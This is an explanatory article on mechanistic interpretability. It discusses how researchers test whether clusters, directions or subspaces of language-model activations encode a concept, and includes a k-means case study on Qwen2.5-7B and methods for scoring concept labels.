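# Finding out whether a cluster or subspace of a language model's activations encodes a concept

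## What it means for part of a model's activations to encode a concept

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. For each prediction, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study these numbers to work out how the model arrives at its output. When they record activations on a large body of text, they often find structure that nobody designed, such as activations that fall into groups or vary mostly along a few dimensions. They might read the passages behind one group, notice that all of them come from court judgments, and write that the group "encodes" the concept of a judgment. But "encodes" can mean several different things, and evidence that a group encodes a concept in one sense may not show that it does in another.

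Researchers can also start with a concept, collect labelled examples of it, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect it in the model's activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) points out that a probe finds only what someone has already defined well enough to label. Starting with groups of activations avoids that limit, but someone then has to guess a name for each group. The possible names vary widely. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) uses "concept" for any pattern or property that a model has learned to represent and a person can describe, including words beginning with "anti-", grammatical roles such as direct object, and the names of capital cities.

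### Tokens, activations and the residual stream

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Just as three numbers specify a point in ordinary space, the several thousand numbers in an activation specify a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, so activations can be near each other or far apart. A token's activation also depends on the tokens before it, because the layers mix in information from them. For example, the word "bank" has a different activation after "river" than after "savings".

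Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave a widely used description of how this happens in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Each token starts with an embedding, a list of numbers that the model stores for that item of its vocabulary. Every layer takes the current list as input and adds its own result to it. The running sum is the residual stream. If h_ℓ is its value after layer ℓ, then

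h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

where a_ℓ comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and m_ℓ from a feed-forward network, which processes each token by itself. After the last layer, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding. This gives one score for each vocabulary item, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

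The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer only adds to the stream, so what one layer writes stays there until another cancels it. The individual coordinates are not special, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate to represent anything on its own, so researchers look for directions, subspaces and clusters instead.

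### Directions, subspaces and clusters

Three dimensions are enough to show the geometry. An example activation is x = (2, 1, 3). A direction is a line through the space, described by a vector of length 1, such as u₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The score of x on this direction is the dot product of x and u₁, 0.6·2 + 0.8·1 + 0·3 = 2.

A subspace is a flat part of the space that one or more directions span. Add u₂ = (0, 0, 1), which stands at right angles to u₁, and the two span a plane. Write them as the columns of a matrix U. Since the columns have length 1 and are perpendicular, U is an orthonormal basis of the plane, and the coordinates of x in it are

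Uᵀx = (2, 3).

Multiplying the coordinates by U gives the projection of x onto the plane, UUᵀx = (1.2, 1.6, 3). The plane misses the rest of x, which is (0.8, −0.6, 0). Every activation has a projection onto every subspace, so a subspace does not divide tokens into members and non-members, and only the coordinates differ from token to token. We can also choose any pair of perpendicular axes inside the plane. If we turn both axes by 45 degrees, the same projection has coordinates (3.54, −0.71) or (3.54, 0.71), depending on which way the second axis points. A concept read off a single axis may therefore depend partly on the choice of axes.

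A cluster is a group of activations that lie closer to one another than to the rest, and its centroid is their mean. Algorithms such as k-means, which sorts points into k groups around k centroids, find clusters without any labels. A cluster is defined by its location, so there may be no direction along which its members score highest. Imagine a plane in which the names of months lie around (1, 1), while weekdays, numbers, seasons and place names lie around (0, 1), (2, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 2). Along a direction (a, b), the centroid of the months scores a + b, and the other four centroids score b, 2a + b, a and a + 2b. Those four scores average a + b, and they are all equal only if a and b are both zero, which is not a direction. At least one of the four groups therefore always scores higher than the months. But a rule that selects points within 0.5 of (1, 1) isolates the months. Real activation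 spaces have thousands of dimensions, which gives a threshold along one direction more room to separate a cluster but doesn't guarantee that it will. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to methods that look only for single directions in *From Directions to Regions*.

Conversely, a subspace can be full of information and contain no clusters. Suppose a model places every mention of a time on a circle, with one full turn for the 168 hours of the week, and the mentions spread evenly. The two coordinates together give the hour exactly, but the circle has no gaps, so k-means would cut it at arbitrary places and return as many groups as the user requested. One coordinate alone nearly always leaves two possible hours. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from its interpretability team, suggests a test for this kind of layout.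 If "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for one continuous representation and against seven separate directions that happen to occur together.

### Tools for taking activations apart and changing them

One activation probably carries many concepts at once, such as the token's identity, its grammatical role, the topic and the language. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, provided that each concept is present on only a few tokens. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that is trained to separate these concepts. Its encoder turns an activation into a very long list of strengths, almost all of them zero, and its decoder scales a learned direction by each strength and adds the results to rebuild the activation. Each direction, with its strength on every token, is an SAE feature. The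 rebuilt activation is only approximate, and the errors can make the model worse at predicting text. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, the model predicted text only about as well as one with a tenth of its pretraining compute.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes an activation from an earlier layer and applies the unembedding, which the model normally uses only at the end, to produce a ranking of output tokens. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) explains that this can work because later layers add to the same residual stream, and the last ones often change it very little. The ranking reflects only the activation's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers.

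Activation patching changes the computation. For example, one can run a model on "the capital of France is", replace one activation with the corresponding one from "the capital of Italy is", and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, the replaced activation matters for the difference between the two prompts. The test doesn't show whether the activation matters for what the prompts have in common, such as that the answer is a city. One can also patch a single subspace. If the other input has coordinates (−1, 0) in the plane above, the patched activation keeps the remainder of x and takes the new coordinates, which gives (0.8, −0.6, 0) − u₁ = (0.2, −1.4, 0).

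Steering changes an activation in a chosen way and lets the model continue writing. To steer with a direction, one adds a multiple of it to the activation. A cluster's centroid μ is a point in the space rather than an offset that can be added to any activation, so Shafran and colleagues instead move the activation x part of the way to μ, to (1 − α)x + αμ with α between 0 and 1.

### Why the recordings come from web text

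Researchers who don't know what a group stands for can't choose inputs to suit it, so they usually run the model on varied text that resembles its training data. Feldhus and Kopf list the corpora used in a range of studies, and most are broad collections of web pages, such as C4, FineWeb and RedPajama. The Pile, which EleutherAI released in 2020, is more mixed. It combines 22 collections, including web pages, books, Wikipedia, scientific papers, program code, court opinions and chat logs. Shafran and colleagues trained each of their decompositions on 100 million activations produced by text from the Pile.

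The mix of text in the corpus affects which concepts one can find. A corpus with a lot of code will produce many groups of code, and a concept that rarely occurs in the corpus will not form its own group even if the model has it. For example, according to Sharkey and colleagues, SAEs trained on pretraining text generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on text in chat format have one. A concept's absence from a map of web text is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

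### Three claims in one verb

Suppose now that a researcher reports a cluster that "encodes" a concept C.

The weakest reading, coherence, is that the driving inputs (the tokens whose activations fall in the cluster) share C. This is a claim about the cluster's contents, and reading a sample of driving inputs is a quick way to check it, but the test is easy to pass. Sharkey and colleagues warn that readers bring their own expectations to such samples, and that the strongest examples often suggest a plausible explanation even for an arbitrarily chosen direction.

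A cluster can be coherent under a label that doesn't explain why its inputs are grouped together. Everything in this drawer is metal, but so are the pans, the taps and the door handles, so "metal" doesn't explain why these objects are in the drawer. "Cutlery" is a better label because few objects outside the drawer are cutlery. A stronger reading of "encodes" therefore also requires selectivity, meaning that C applies to the cluster's inputs and few others. Tree rings meet this standard. A stump with forty rings came from a tree about forty years old, and trees of other ages have different counts, so one can infer the number of rings from the age as reliably as the age from the rings.

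Checking selectivity requires looking outside the cluster. Anthropic's notes distinguish specificity, the probability that the concept is present when a detector fires, from sensitivity, the probability that the detector fires when the concept is present. For a cluster and its label, these are precision and recall. The notes describe sensitivity as harder to measure because it requires finding instances of a possibly vague concept in a large corpus. If 950 of a cluster's 1,000 tokens come from legal text, and the corpus contains 100,000 legal tokens, the label "legal text" has 95% precision but less than 1% recall. The right label is probably much narrower, such as "section numbers in statutes". A reader's comment on *an introduction to exemplar partitioning*, a post about a related clustering method, describes how a concept could be split between regions. One region might hold happiness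 together with yellow and sunshine, and another happiness together with tasty food. Someone could label either region "happiness", but neither would contain the whole concept.

But a tree does nothing with its ring count. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), a philosophical paper, uses tree rings as its example of information that exists without any system to use it. The strongest reading of "encodes" is that the model does use the information, and even perfect selectivity does not establish that. Information in the technical sense is cheap. The mutual information between two variables is

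I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) measures the average uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) the uncertainty that is left once Y is known. If half the tokens in a sample are legal text, the uncertainty about whether a given token is legal amounts to 1 bit. A subspace whose coordinates settle the matter carries that bit, whether or not any later layer ever takes those coordinates as input. In a transformer this is a practical worry, because of the way the residual stream works: what an early layer has written remains there by default, and a researcher can decode it long after it has stopped mattering to the output.

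*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something, but leaves open whether all four are necessary. The state carries information about the thing; the system can exploit that information; doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing; and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The paper's example is a street map of Toronto, which carries information both about the streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A traveller's turns depend on the streets shown on the map, so moving one would change where the traveller ends up. The turns don't depend on the ink, so for this traveller the map represents only the streets.

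Patching and steering change a model's activations so that we can see how its output changes. The result supports a label only if the output changes in the way we would expect if the label were right. If pushing the activations towards a supposed "court judgment" centroid makes the model produce nothing but commas, that effect doesn't support the label. The size of the push also matters, because Sharkey and colleagues note that perturbations can take a model outside the conditions of its training and bring out unusual behaviour. The effects of a large push can therefore be poor evidence of how the model handles ordinary text.

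A model can also use a concept when no single region of its activations is selective for it. Shafran and colleagues find that a broad concept such as emotion tends to spread over several neighbouring regions, each with a narrower theme. A model could depend constantly on the emotional tone of a passage, and any one of those regions would still fail as "the emotion cluster" because most emotional text lies outside it. In that case, it makes sense to try a narrower label or to test the neighbouring regions as one group.

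## A complete run with k-means on one layer of Qwen2.5-7B

In 2026, one researcher used k-means to carry out most stages of such an exploration, from raw text to an intervention on the model. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba with about seven billion parameters and 28 layers. The method is simple and takes little enough compute to copy, and the clusters look convincing. The run gives good evidence that the clusters are coherent and a little evidence that the model uses them, but it doesn't test whether any label is selective.

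### From documents to points on a sphere

The researcher sampled 50,000 documents from the Pile, discarded any shorter than 512 tokens and cut the others off after the 512th. The researcher then ran the model on each document and recorded the residual stream after layer 20 for every token except the first. This gave nearly 25 million activations, and the researcher fitted k-means to a random million of them.

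Dropping position 0 is a sensible precaution because, in many transformers, the first token's activation has a much larger norm than the others, whatever the word is. The first token also has no earlier context to shape its activation.

Before clustering, the researcher subtracted the mean activation m from each activation x and divided the result by its length:

x̂ = (x − m) / ‖x − m‖

For example, suppose the mean is (10, 0) and three activations are x = (11, 1), y = (11, −1) and z = (14, 4). Here x is 2 away from y and 4.2 away from z, so k-means would be more likely to group x with y. Subtracting the mean gives x = (1, 1), y = (1, −1) and z = (4, 4). Now x and z point in the same direction, though z is four times as long, and y is at right angles to both. Dividing each vector by its length then makes x and z the same point.

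Dividing each activation by its length (normalising) keeps a few very long ones from dominating k-means, which uses squared distances. Once every activation has length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so "near" now means "in a similar direction from the mean". Subtracting the mean (centring) matters only because of the normalising, since moving all the points together leaves the distances between them unchanged. Seen from the origin, x is about ten degrees from y and eleven from z, so normalising without centring would put all three in one small patch of the sphere. Exemplar Partitioning, the clustering method in *an introduction to exemplar partitioning*, also centres and normalises the activations.

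This clustering ignores the length of activation vectors, so it can't distinguish mild from intense versions of a concept if the model represents them as shorter and longer vectors in the same direction.

### The k-means steps and the choice of k

k-means starts with k provisional centroids. It assigns each activation to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the mean of the activations it has just received, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to make

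Σᵢ ‖x̂ᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

small, where μ_c(i) is the centroid of the cluster that contains activation i. Neither step can increase this sum, so the procedure always settles, but it may settle on a poor arrangement that depends on the starting centroids. The usual remedy is to run it from several random starts and keep the best result.

K-means resembles an SAE limited to one feature per token. An SAE can represent a token as French, a verb, and part of a recipe by adding three directions together. K-means assigns that token to a single cluster, and the property that moves the activation furthest tends to determine which one.

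The researcher first made 64 clusters, then split each in two and kept splitting until there were 2,048. Each split used only the activations in the parent cluster. A cluster's address records its path through the tree, so 46.01110 is the cluster reached from first-level cluster 46 by taking branches 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0. Finally, the researcher assigned each of the nearly 25 million activations to the nearest of the 2,048 centroids.

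Building a tree takes much less computation than running k-means directly with 2,048 clusters. The direct method compares each activation with 2,048 centroids on every pass, while one pass at each level of the tree takes 64 comparisons at the first level and two at each of the five later splits, or 74 in total. But later splits cannot reunite activations that the first level separated, and every split produces two groups even when the parent cluster has no natural division.

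Nothing in the data singled out 64 or 2,048 as the right number of clusters. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), Fahim Dalvi and colleagues used 1,000 clusters per layer to avoid getting many clusters of over 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five different words. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani used 600 in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (2024). They report that anything from 600 to 1,000 had been satisfactory in the earlier work, and that the elbow and silhouette methods, two standard ways to choose k from the data, had given inconsistent results.

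The number of clusters also limits how rare a concept can be and still have its own cluster. With 25 million activations in 2,048 clusters, the average cluster has about 12,000 members. A concept that occurs once per million tokens would have only 25 activations, which would almost certainly end up in a cluster about something else.

### What the clusters held

The researcher read the snippets whose tokens lay closest to each centroid and named what they had in common. The names for the first 64 clusters included "adjectives", "verbs", "nouns", "place names", "biomedical stuff" and "drug codes", so grammar and subject matter appeared at the same level. The biomedical clusters probably arose partly because the Pile contains a lot of biomedical writing.

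The noun cluster's first two rounds of splitting made sense, dividing it into physical things and social or abstract ones, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. The verb cluster's first split was less clean, with "is", "was", "are" and "be" on both sides. Other splits also put the same words on both sides, or produced a cluster that had collapsed onto one word. The procedure has to divide every cluster, so splits like these are expected, and any split needs its own evidence before anyone treats it as a meaningful distinction.

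Several clusters contained the word "in", all of them descended from first-level cluster 28. The researcher labelled one "in after a verb", another "in within medical contexts" and a third "in as the start of a sentence". Layer 20 therefore seems to encode how a word is used as well as which word it is. But the labels can't all be exact rules, because they overlap. In "the mutation was observed in patients", "in" follows a verb in a medical context, yet k-means assigns it to only one cluster. To find out which label is more accurate, one would have to collect such cases and check which clusters they are in.

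The researcher also searched for consecutive tokens that belonged to a chosen sequence of clusters. Searching for a cluster of "was" and "were", then one of "inaugurative verbs", then one of "in" returned phrases of the expected kind. So did searches for the other five combinations of two verb clusters with the prepositions "in", "by" and "to". The clusters are therefore useful for search, but these results add little evidence about what they mean. Neighbouring words in real text nearly always fit together, so searching for three coherent clusters in sequence will usually return coherent phrases.

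### Actual clusters against decoys

To measure coherence without relying on one person's reading, the researcher used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge. For each cluster, the researcher removed duplicate snippets and kept the 20 closest to the centroid. Each snippet showed a marked token with up to 25 tokens of context on either side. In every trial, the researcher gave the judge two shuffled sets of 20 snippets. The actual set came from a single cluster, while the decoy set had one random snippet from each of 20 other clusters. The judge had to pick the actual set, so guessing would be right half the time.

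Over 500 trials, the judge was right about 97% of the time. Its accuracy was already near perfect with 64 clusters and rose only slightly with more. On the features of an SAE for the same layer, the judge scored about 79%, also over 500 trials. The margin of error is about 1.5 points for the first score and 3.6 for the second, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

If the judge always recognised a coherent set and guessed on the rest, a score of 97% would mean that about 6% of the clusters lacked a recognisable theme, and a score of 79% would mean that about 42% of the SAE features lacked one. That would be a large difference between the methods if the comparison were fair.

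It probably wasn't, as the researcher acknowledged. For the clusters, the test drew on 10.32 million activations, or about 161,000 candidates for each of the first 64. The 20 snippets in an actual set were therefore the top 0.01%. The SAE has 65,536 features, and the researcher counted only about 39 candidates for each, so 20 snippets were about half of the candidates and could include many on which the feature was barely active. Such weak examples are harder to interpret. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, found that accuracy on a similar test was up to 20% higher for a feature's strongest examples than for its weakest.

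The count of 39 is doubtful. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, based its display of this SAE on 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. One feature is active on 7% of them, or roughly 148,000 tokens. The 39 candidates are therefore probably examples that the website had stored, not all the tokens on which an average feature is active. If so, "about half" applies only to the snippets the researcher had, and the real share depends on how the website chose what to store. Until someone repeats the test with snippets from matching depths, the 18-point gap is weak evidence about whether clusters or SAE features are more coherent.

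Paulo and Belrose use a design that avoids this problem. Their judge sees five examples and has to find the one on which the feature isn't active. The other four all come from the same tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths, and the final score averages over all ten tenths. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves on 105 features and averaged 64% accuracy, rising to 78% on the strongest examples.

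For clusters, one could sample in the same way from bands at different distances from the centroid. The outer bands matter because k-means assigns every token to a cluster, even if it fits poorly, and a test on the 20 nearest snippets leaves out the tokens that fit poorly.

Even with a fairer comparison, a high score wouldn't show that a cluster encodes a concept. Suppose a cluster contains only the word "in". Its actual set has 20 snippets with "in" marked, while the decoy set has 20 with mostly different words marked, so the judge can choose correctly without reading the context. Even an untrained network could produce such clusters, because identical words start from the same embedding. Passing the test shows only that the snippets have something recognisable in common, and it can't support the "medical contexts" part of "in within medical contexts".

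The test would be stricter if all 20 decoys came from the other "in" clusters. Both sets would then have the same marked word, so the judge could tell them apart only by context. If it still picked out the medical set, it would be responding to something closer to the proposed label.

### Replacing an activation with a centroid

The researcher then tested whether the clusters affect what the model writes. The method was to take the activation h of a prompt's last token after layer 20 and replace it with

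h′ = m + ‖h − m‖ · μ/‖μ‖

where μ is the centroid of the chosen cluster and m is again the mean activation. The new activation points from the mean towards the centroid but lies as far from the mean as the original did. Keeping that distance guards against the side effects of an oversized push. The researcher made the replacement only once, but the model stores intermediate results for each token and consults them as it continues, so the change can affect everything it writes afterwards.

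In the first example, the prompt was program code ending in "import java". Without patching, the model continued with ".io.InputStream", a standard part of the Java language. The researcher patched in the centroid of a cluster whose snippets mostly showed the word "org" in similar import lines, and the model continued with ".jboss.modules.ModuleIdentifier", which belongs after "org". In the second example, the prompt broke off mid-sentence after "was". When the researcher patched in the centroid of a cluster of sentence-final full stops, the model wrote a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence.

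Both results match the labels and show that later layers can use a centroid as if it were a real activation. But the researcher shows only these two examples, with no success rate over many clusters and no comparison with randomly chosen centroids. They are also easy cases, because each cluster consists largely of one token and the patch replaces the whole activation, which is close to swapping one token for another. A more informative experiment would take a prompt that ends in an ordinary "in", patch in the centroid of the medical "in" cluster, and count how often the continuation turns medical. Since the token would stay the same, a change of subject would have to come from other information in the centroid.

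### Earlier clusterings of activations

The researcher credited a 1990 study as a forerunner but didn't know of any earlier work that used clustering to discover features in large language models. Such work did exist, and it had already run into several of the problems above.

The forerunner was Elman's *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in short artificial sentences made from a vocabulary of 29 words. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and feeds its previous internal state back in. He averaged the network's internal activations for each word over all its contexts and clustered the 29 averages. Verbs separated from nouns, and the nouns divided further into animate and inanimate, though training hadn't included labels for these categories.

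In a footnote crediting Tony Plate, Elman warns that the averaging might have created this result. The activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of one class tend to follow the same kinds of words, so their averages would be similar even if the network had learned nothing. Elman therefore clustered all of the roughly 27,000 individual activations, and reports the same tree, with no occurrence of a word on another word's branch. Within the branch for "boy", occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly grouped together, as did those at the end. Similarly, the Qwen run produced separate clusters for "in".

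k-means itself had reached language networks by 1998. Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues, in *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied it to a network of Elman's type that predicted the next word class in a school reader. They tried between 6 and 22 clusters and then checked how much of the network's skill the clusters preserved. To do so, they treated each cluster as a state, recorded which state usually followed which, and used this table to make the predictions. With 18 clusters, the table was right 60% of the time, against 69% for the network. This test goes beyond coherence, because clusters that ignored what the network needed for its predictions would have scored badly.

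The closest precedents come from the group that studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Dalvi and colleagues used agglomerative clustering, which builds a tree by starting with every activation as its own cluster and repeatedly merging the two most similar clusters. This requires storing the distance between every pair of activations. Hawasly and colleagues needed about 450 gigabytes of memory to cluster 245,000 words this way, but only 14 gigabytes to cluster 906,000 words with k-means. For the 25 million activations from Qwen, the table of distances would have over 300 trillion entries.

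Hawasly and colleagues also measured cluster quality more strictly than by a judge's impression. They used text in which every word had a grammatical tag, such as "past-tense verb" or "plural noun", and called a cluster aligned if at least 95% of its words shared a tag. On the same 245,000 words, 60% of the k-means clusters were aligned, compared with 48% of the agglomerative ones. With all 906,000 words, the k-means figure rose to 68%. These scores are inflated because the team had first fine-tuned BERT on the tagging task, which pulls its activations towards the tags.

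They then applied k-means to Llama-2-7B, without that extra training. At layer 20, only 27.5% of the clusters were aligned. The others may still be meaningful. For example, a cluster of words about medicine would fail because it mixes nouns with verbs. Whether a cluster passes therefore depends on the test, since it can look coherent to a judge and still not match any concept on a given list.

Their second measure, coverage, is the share of tags that have at least one aligned cluster, and it was 56% for the same layer. High coverage is much easier to reach than high recall, because a tag counts as covered when one cluster consists almost entirely of words with that tag, even if most of the words with that tag are in other clusters. The team ignored clusters with five or fewer different words, so a cluster containing only "in" would not count, but a single cluster of six different prepositions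 would cover prepositions.

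## Writing the concept label and testing it on new text

The labels from the Qwen run, such as "in after a verb" and "in within medical contexts", are useful notes, but they overlap, so we can't use them to decide which cluster a given "in" should belong to. A testable label must be a rule for deciding whether any token, in its context, belongs to the cluster.

Many published labels are too vague to test. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons, which are individual numbers inside a model's feed-forward networks. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to". One of them, "mentions of pizza and related food items", leaves it unclear whether mozzarella or lasagne counts. Another label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether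 question marks count. Someone defending labels like these can stretch them to cover a counterexample, so no result counts against them.

### Which inputs to read first

A label should describe the whole cluster, so the person writing it has to read more than the members nearest the centroid. Suppose the nearest twenty are all "in" before a city, while the outer half of the cluster is "in" before a month. Someone who reads only the nearest twenty will label the cluster "'in' before a city" and have no reason to doubt it.

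Sampling from bands at different distances from the centroid helps here too, as it would in the coherence test. For a single direction, the bands cover the range of scores, including strongly negative ones, which may have their own theme. A subspace of several dimensions has no single ranking, so researchers compare inputs whose projections lie close together, which form a preimage. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which writes its labels in a structured language, uses similar sampling when it scores the labels. It takes 50 texts that activate an SAE feature, drawn from ten bands of activation strength, and adds 50 random texts.

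The snippets should also stop at the marked token. Models such as Qwen read from left to right, so the activation of "in" contains nothing about the words that follow it. In the Qwen run, each snippet showed up to 25 tokens on both sides, which gave the judge information that the model didn't have. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, cut each example sentence at the token in question before they show it to the model that writes their labels. (BERT reads in both directions, so for BERT the later words do matter.)

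It helps to set some documents aside before reading any, so that the label can be tested on unread text. The snippets that suggested the label can't be used for this test, because it will fit them even if it fits no other text.

### Rival explanations

If the snippets someone reads from a cluster all resemble "Marie Curie was born in", with "in" marked, six explanations fit every snippet. The cluster could encode the token "in" wherever it appears, prepositions in general, a position near the start of a document (where sentences like this tend to appear), the topic of biography, encyclopedia text, or the model's prediction that a place name or year comes next. Reading more snippets of the same kind can't decide between these explanations.

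Writing down several possible labels before choosing one helps, because the first plausible label makes the others harder to see. Simple counts will then rule out some of them, such as how many different words the cluster contains, how far into their documents its members occur, which collections they come from, and what the model predicts after each one. These counts need to be compared with those for the whole corpus. If 60% of a cluster comes from Wikipedia, that is informative when Wikipedia supplies 5% of all tokens, but not when it supplies 55%.

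The candidate labels that remain usually describe features that occur together in ordinary text. For example, biographies open with births, and encyclopedias contain biographies. To tell the labels apart, the researcher has to find or write texts that fit one label but not another.

### An invented cluster of "in"

Suppose a researcher finds a cluster of 133 tokens in a small corpus. The researcher samples 100 of them and finds that 90 are "in" before a place name, so that label has an estimated precision of 0.9, with a margin of error of about 0.06. The researcher then searches the whole corpus for "in" before a place name and finds 300 cases, of which only 120 are in the cluster, so the recall is 120/300 = 0.4.

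The label must be too wide, because 180 tokens that fit it fall outside the cluster. A researcher who read only the cluster's members would have seen a precision of 0.9 and stopped there. The next step is to read the 120 and the 180 side by side, with the text cut off at "in". Most of the 120 follow "was born", "died" or "lives", while most of the 180 follow nouns, as in "a hotel in Leeds" or "elections in Kenya". This also explains the ten exceptions in the original sample, which include "was born in 1962" and "died in poverty".

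So the researcher narrows the label to "in directly after a verb of birth, death or residence". Of the 133 members, 122 fit it, and the corpus contains 140 such tokens in all. Precision is now 122/133 = 0.92 and recall 122/140 = 0.87. A common way to combine the two is the F1 score,

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

which is low if either of them is low. It rises from 0.55 for the old label to 0.89 for the new one.

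The old label couldn't have been exactly right, because it depended on a word that the model hadn't read yet. If two texts are identical up to and including "She was born in", the activation at "in" is the same whether the next word is "Leeds" or "1962", so it can't distinguish the two texts. A label about what the model predicts at that point could still be right, so "the model is about to name a place" remains an alternative to the new label, as does "biography".

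The new figures are also flattering, because the researcher revised the label on the same text. The fair test uses fresh documents and includes sentences like these, where the rivals disagree about whether the final "in" should fall in the cluster:

| Text up to "in" | Verb of birth, death or residence | About to predict a place name | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once they leave the pond, adult frogs live in | yes | no | no |
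| After Oslo and Berlin, the band plays its last concert in | no | yes | no |
| As a student, the future senator lost all interest in | no | no | yes |

One can check the middle column by looking at the model's actual predictions for each sentence. Other changes to the text test other rival explanations. Moving the frog sentence from the start of a document to its 300th token tests position, rewriting it in the style of a forum post tests the source, and replacing "in" with "near" tests the token.

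The researcher should record the expected answers before running the model. People can disagree about whether a frog "resides" anywhere, and a researcher who has already seen the result will be tempted to decide in favor of the label.

A few well-chosen sentences can provide more evidence than hundreds of ordinary ones. Suppose each frog-like sentence has a 90% chance of landing in the cluster under the verb label and a 10% chance under the place-name rival. If eight of ten such sentences land there, that result is 9⁶, or about 530,000, times more likely under the verb label. Sentences that are equally likely to land in the cluster under both explanations don't change the odds. The calculation assumes that the ten sentences are independent, and ten small variations on one sentence provide little more evidence than a single sentence. It also compares only two explanations. If five of the ten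 had landed in the cluster, it would be sensible to conclude that neither explanation was right.

### Scoring labels without reading everything

This procedure takes perhaps an hour or two per cluster, which is too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons or SAE features. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated both the labelling and the scoring for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, as Feldhus and Kopf describe. GPT-4 wrote a label for each neuron based on the texts that activated it most strongly. A simulator, also GPT-4, then used the label to predict the neuron's activation on every token of a text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Under 1% of the neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8. Feldhus and Kopf give the number as 1,000, and Huang and colleagues as about 1,700.

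Even those labels were poor. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of them in two ways. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active on those words or phrases. They also searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fit the label. When they checked the generated sentences by hand, they found over 95% of them valid. Most of the mistakes involved labels about spelling, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters in a token. A short program can check those labels.

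The average precision was 0.50 and the average recall 0.64. (Huang and colleagues swap the two names.) Half of the tokens that activated a neuron didn't fit its label, and the neuron was inactive on about a third of the phrases that fit it. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive in a sentence about Thursday and active in one about Philadelphia. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. So the labels contained information, but far less than a score above 0.8 suggests. The test was strict in one respect, because it counted any activation above zero.

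Within this group, F1 and the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1. All 300 labels had scores between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. Even so, a researcher couldn't have used the simulation score to pick the best of these top labels.

The reason is that the simulation score used only ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Otherwise, the label can get a perfect score even though it is wrong about half of what it covers. Sampling directly from texts that fit the label reveals the mistake right away.

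The same study shows why tests on groups of neurons need random groups as a baseline. Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier on 16 neurons whose labels resembled the one under test, and F1 rose to 0.73, but 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69. With a single neuron, the corresponding scores were 0.60 and 0.29. Adding neurons had mostly made the task easier for any set of neurons.

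They also tested whether the model used the neurons as the labels implied. They illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron encodes years and the model uses it, giving the neuron the value it takes for the year 2000 should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. The actual tasks included converting units, changing the tense of verbs and naming capital cities. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had much more effect, so the information was present in the network, but the labels were a poor guide to where it was.

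### Detection, fuzzing and easy negatives

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues replaced guessing exact activations with simpler yes-or-no questions. In detection, a judge model receives a label and several texts and decides which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge decides whether every marked token fits the label. In one example from the fuzzing prompt, the label is about the tight end, a position in American football. The judge should accept a text in which "tight end" is marked and reject one about line coaches in which "about" and "men" are marked.

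Fuzzing therefore catches an error that detection misses. If a feature is active only on the names of positions, a judge given the label "American football" will still pick out the right texts, but will have no reason to prefer "tight end" to any other word in them.

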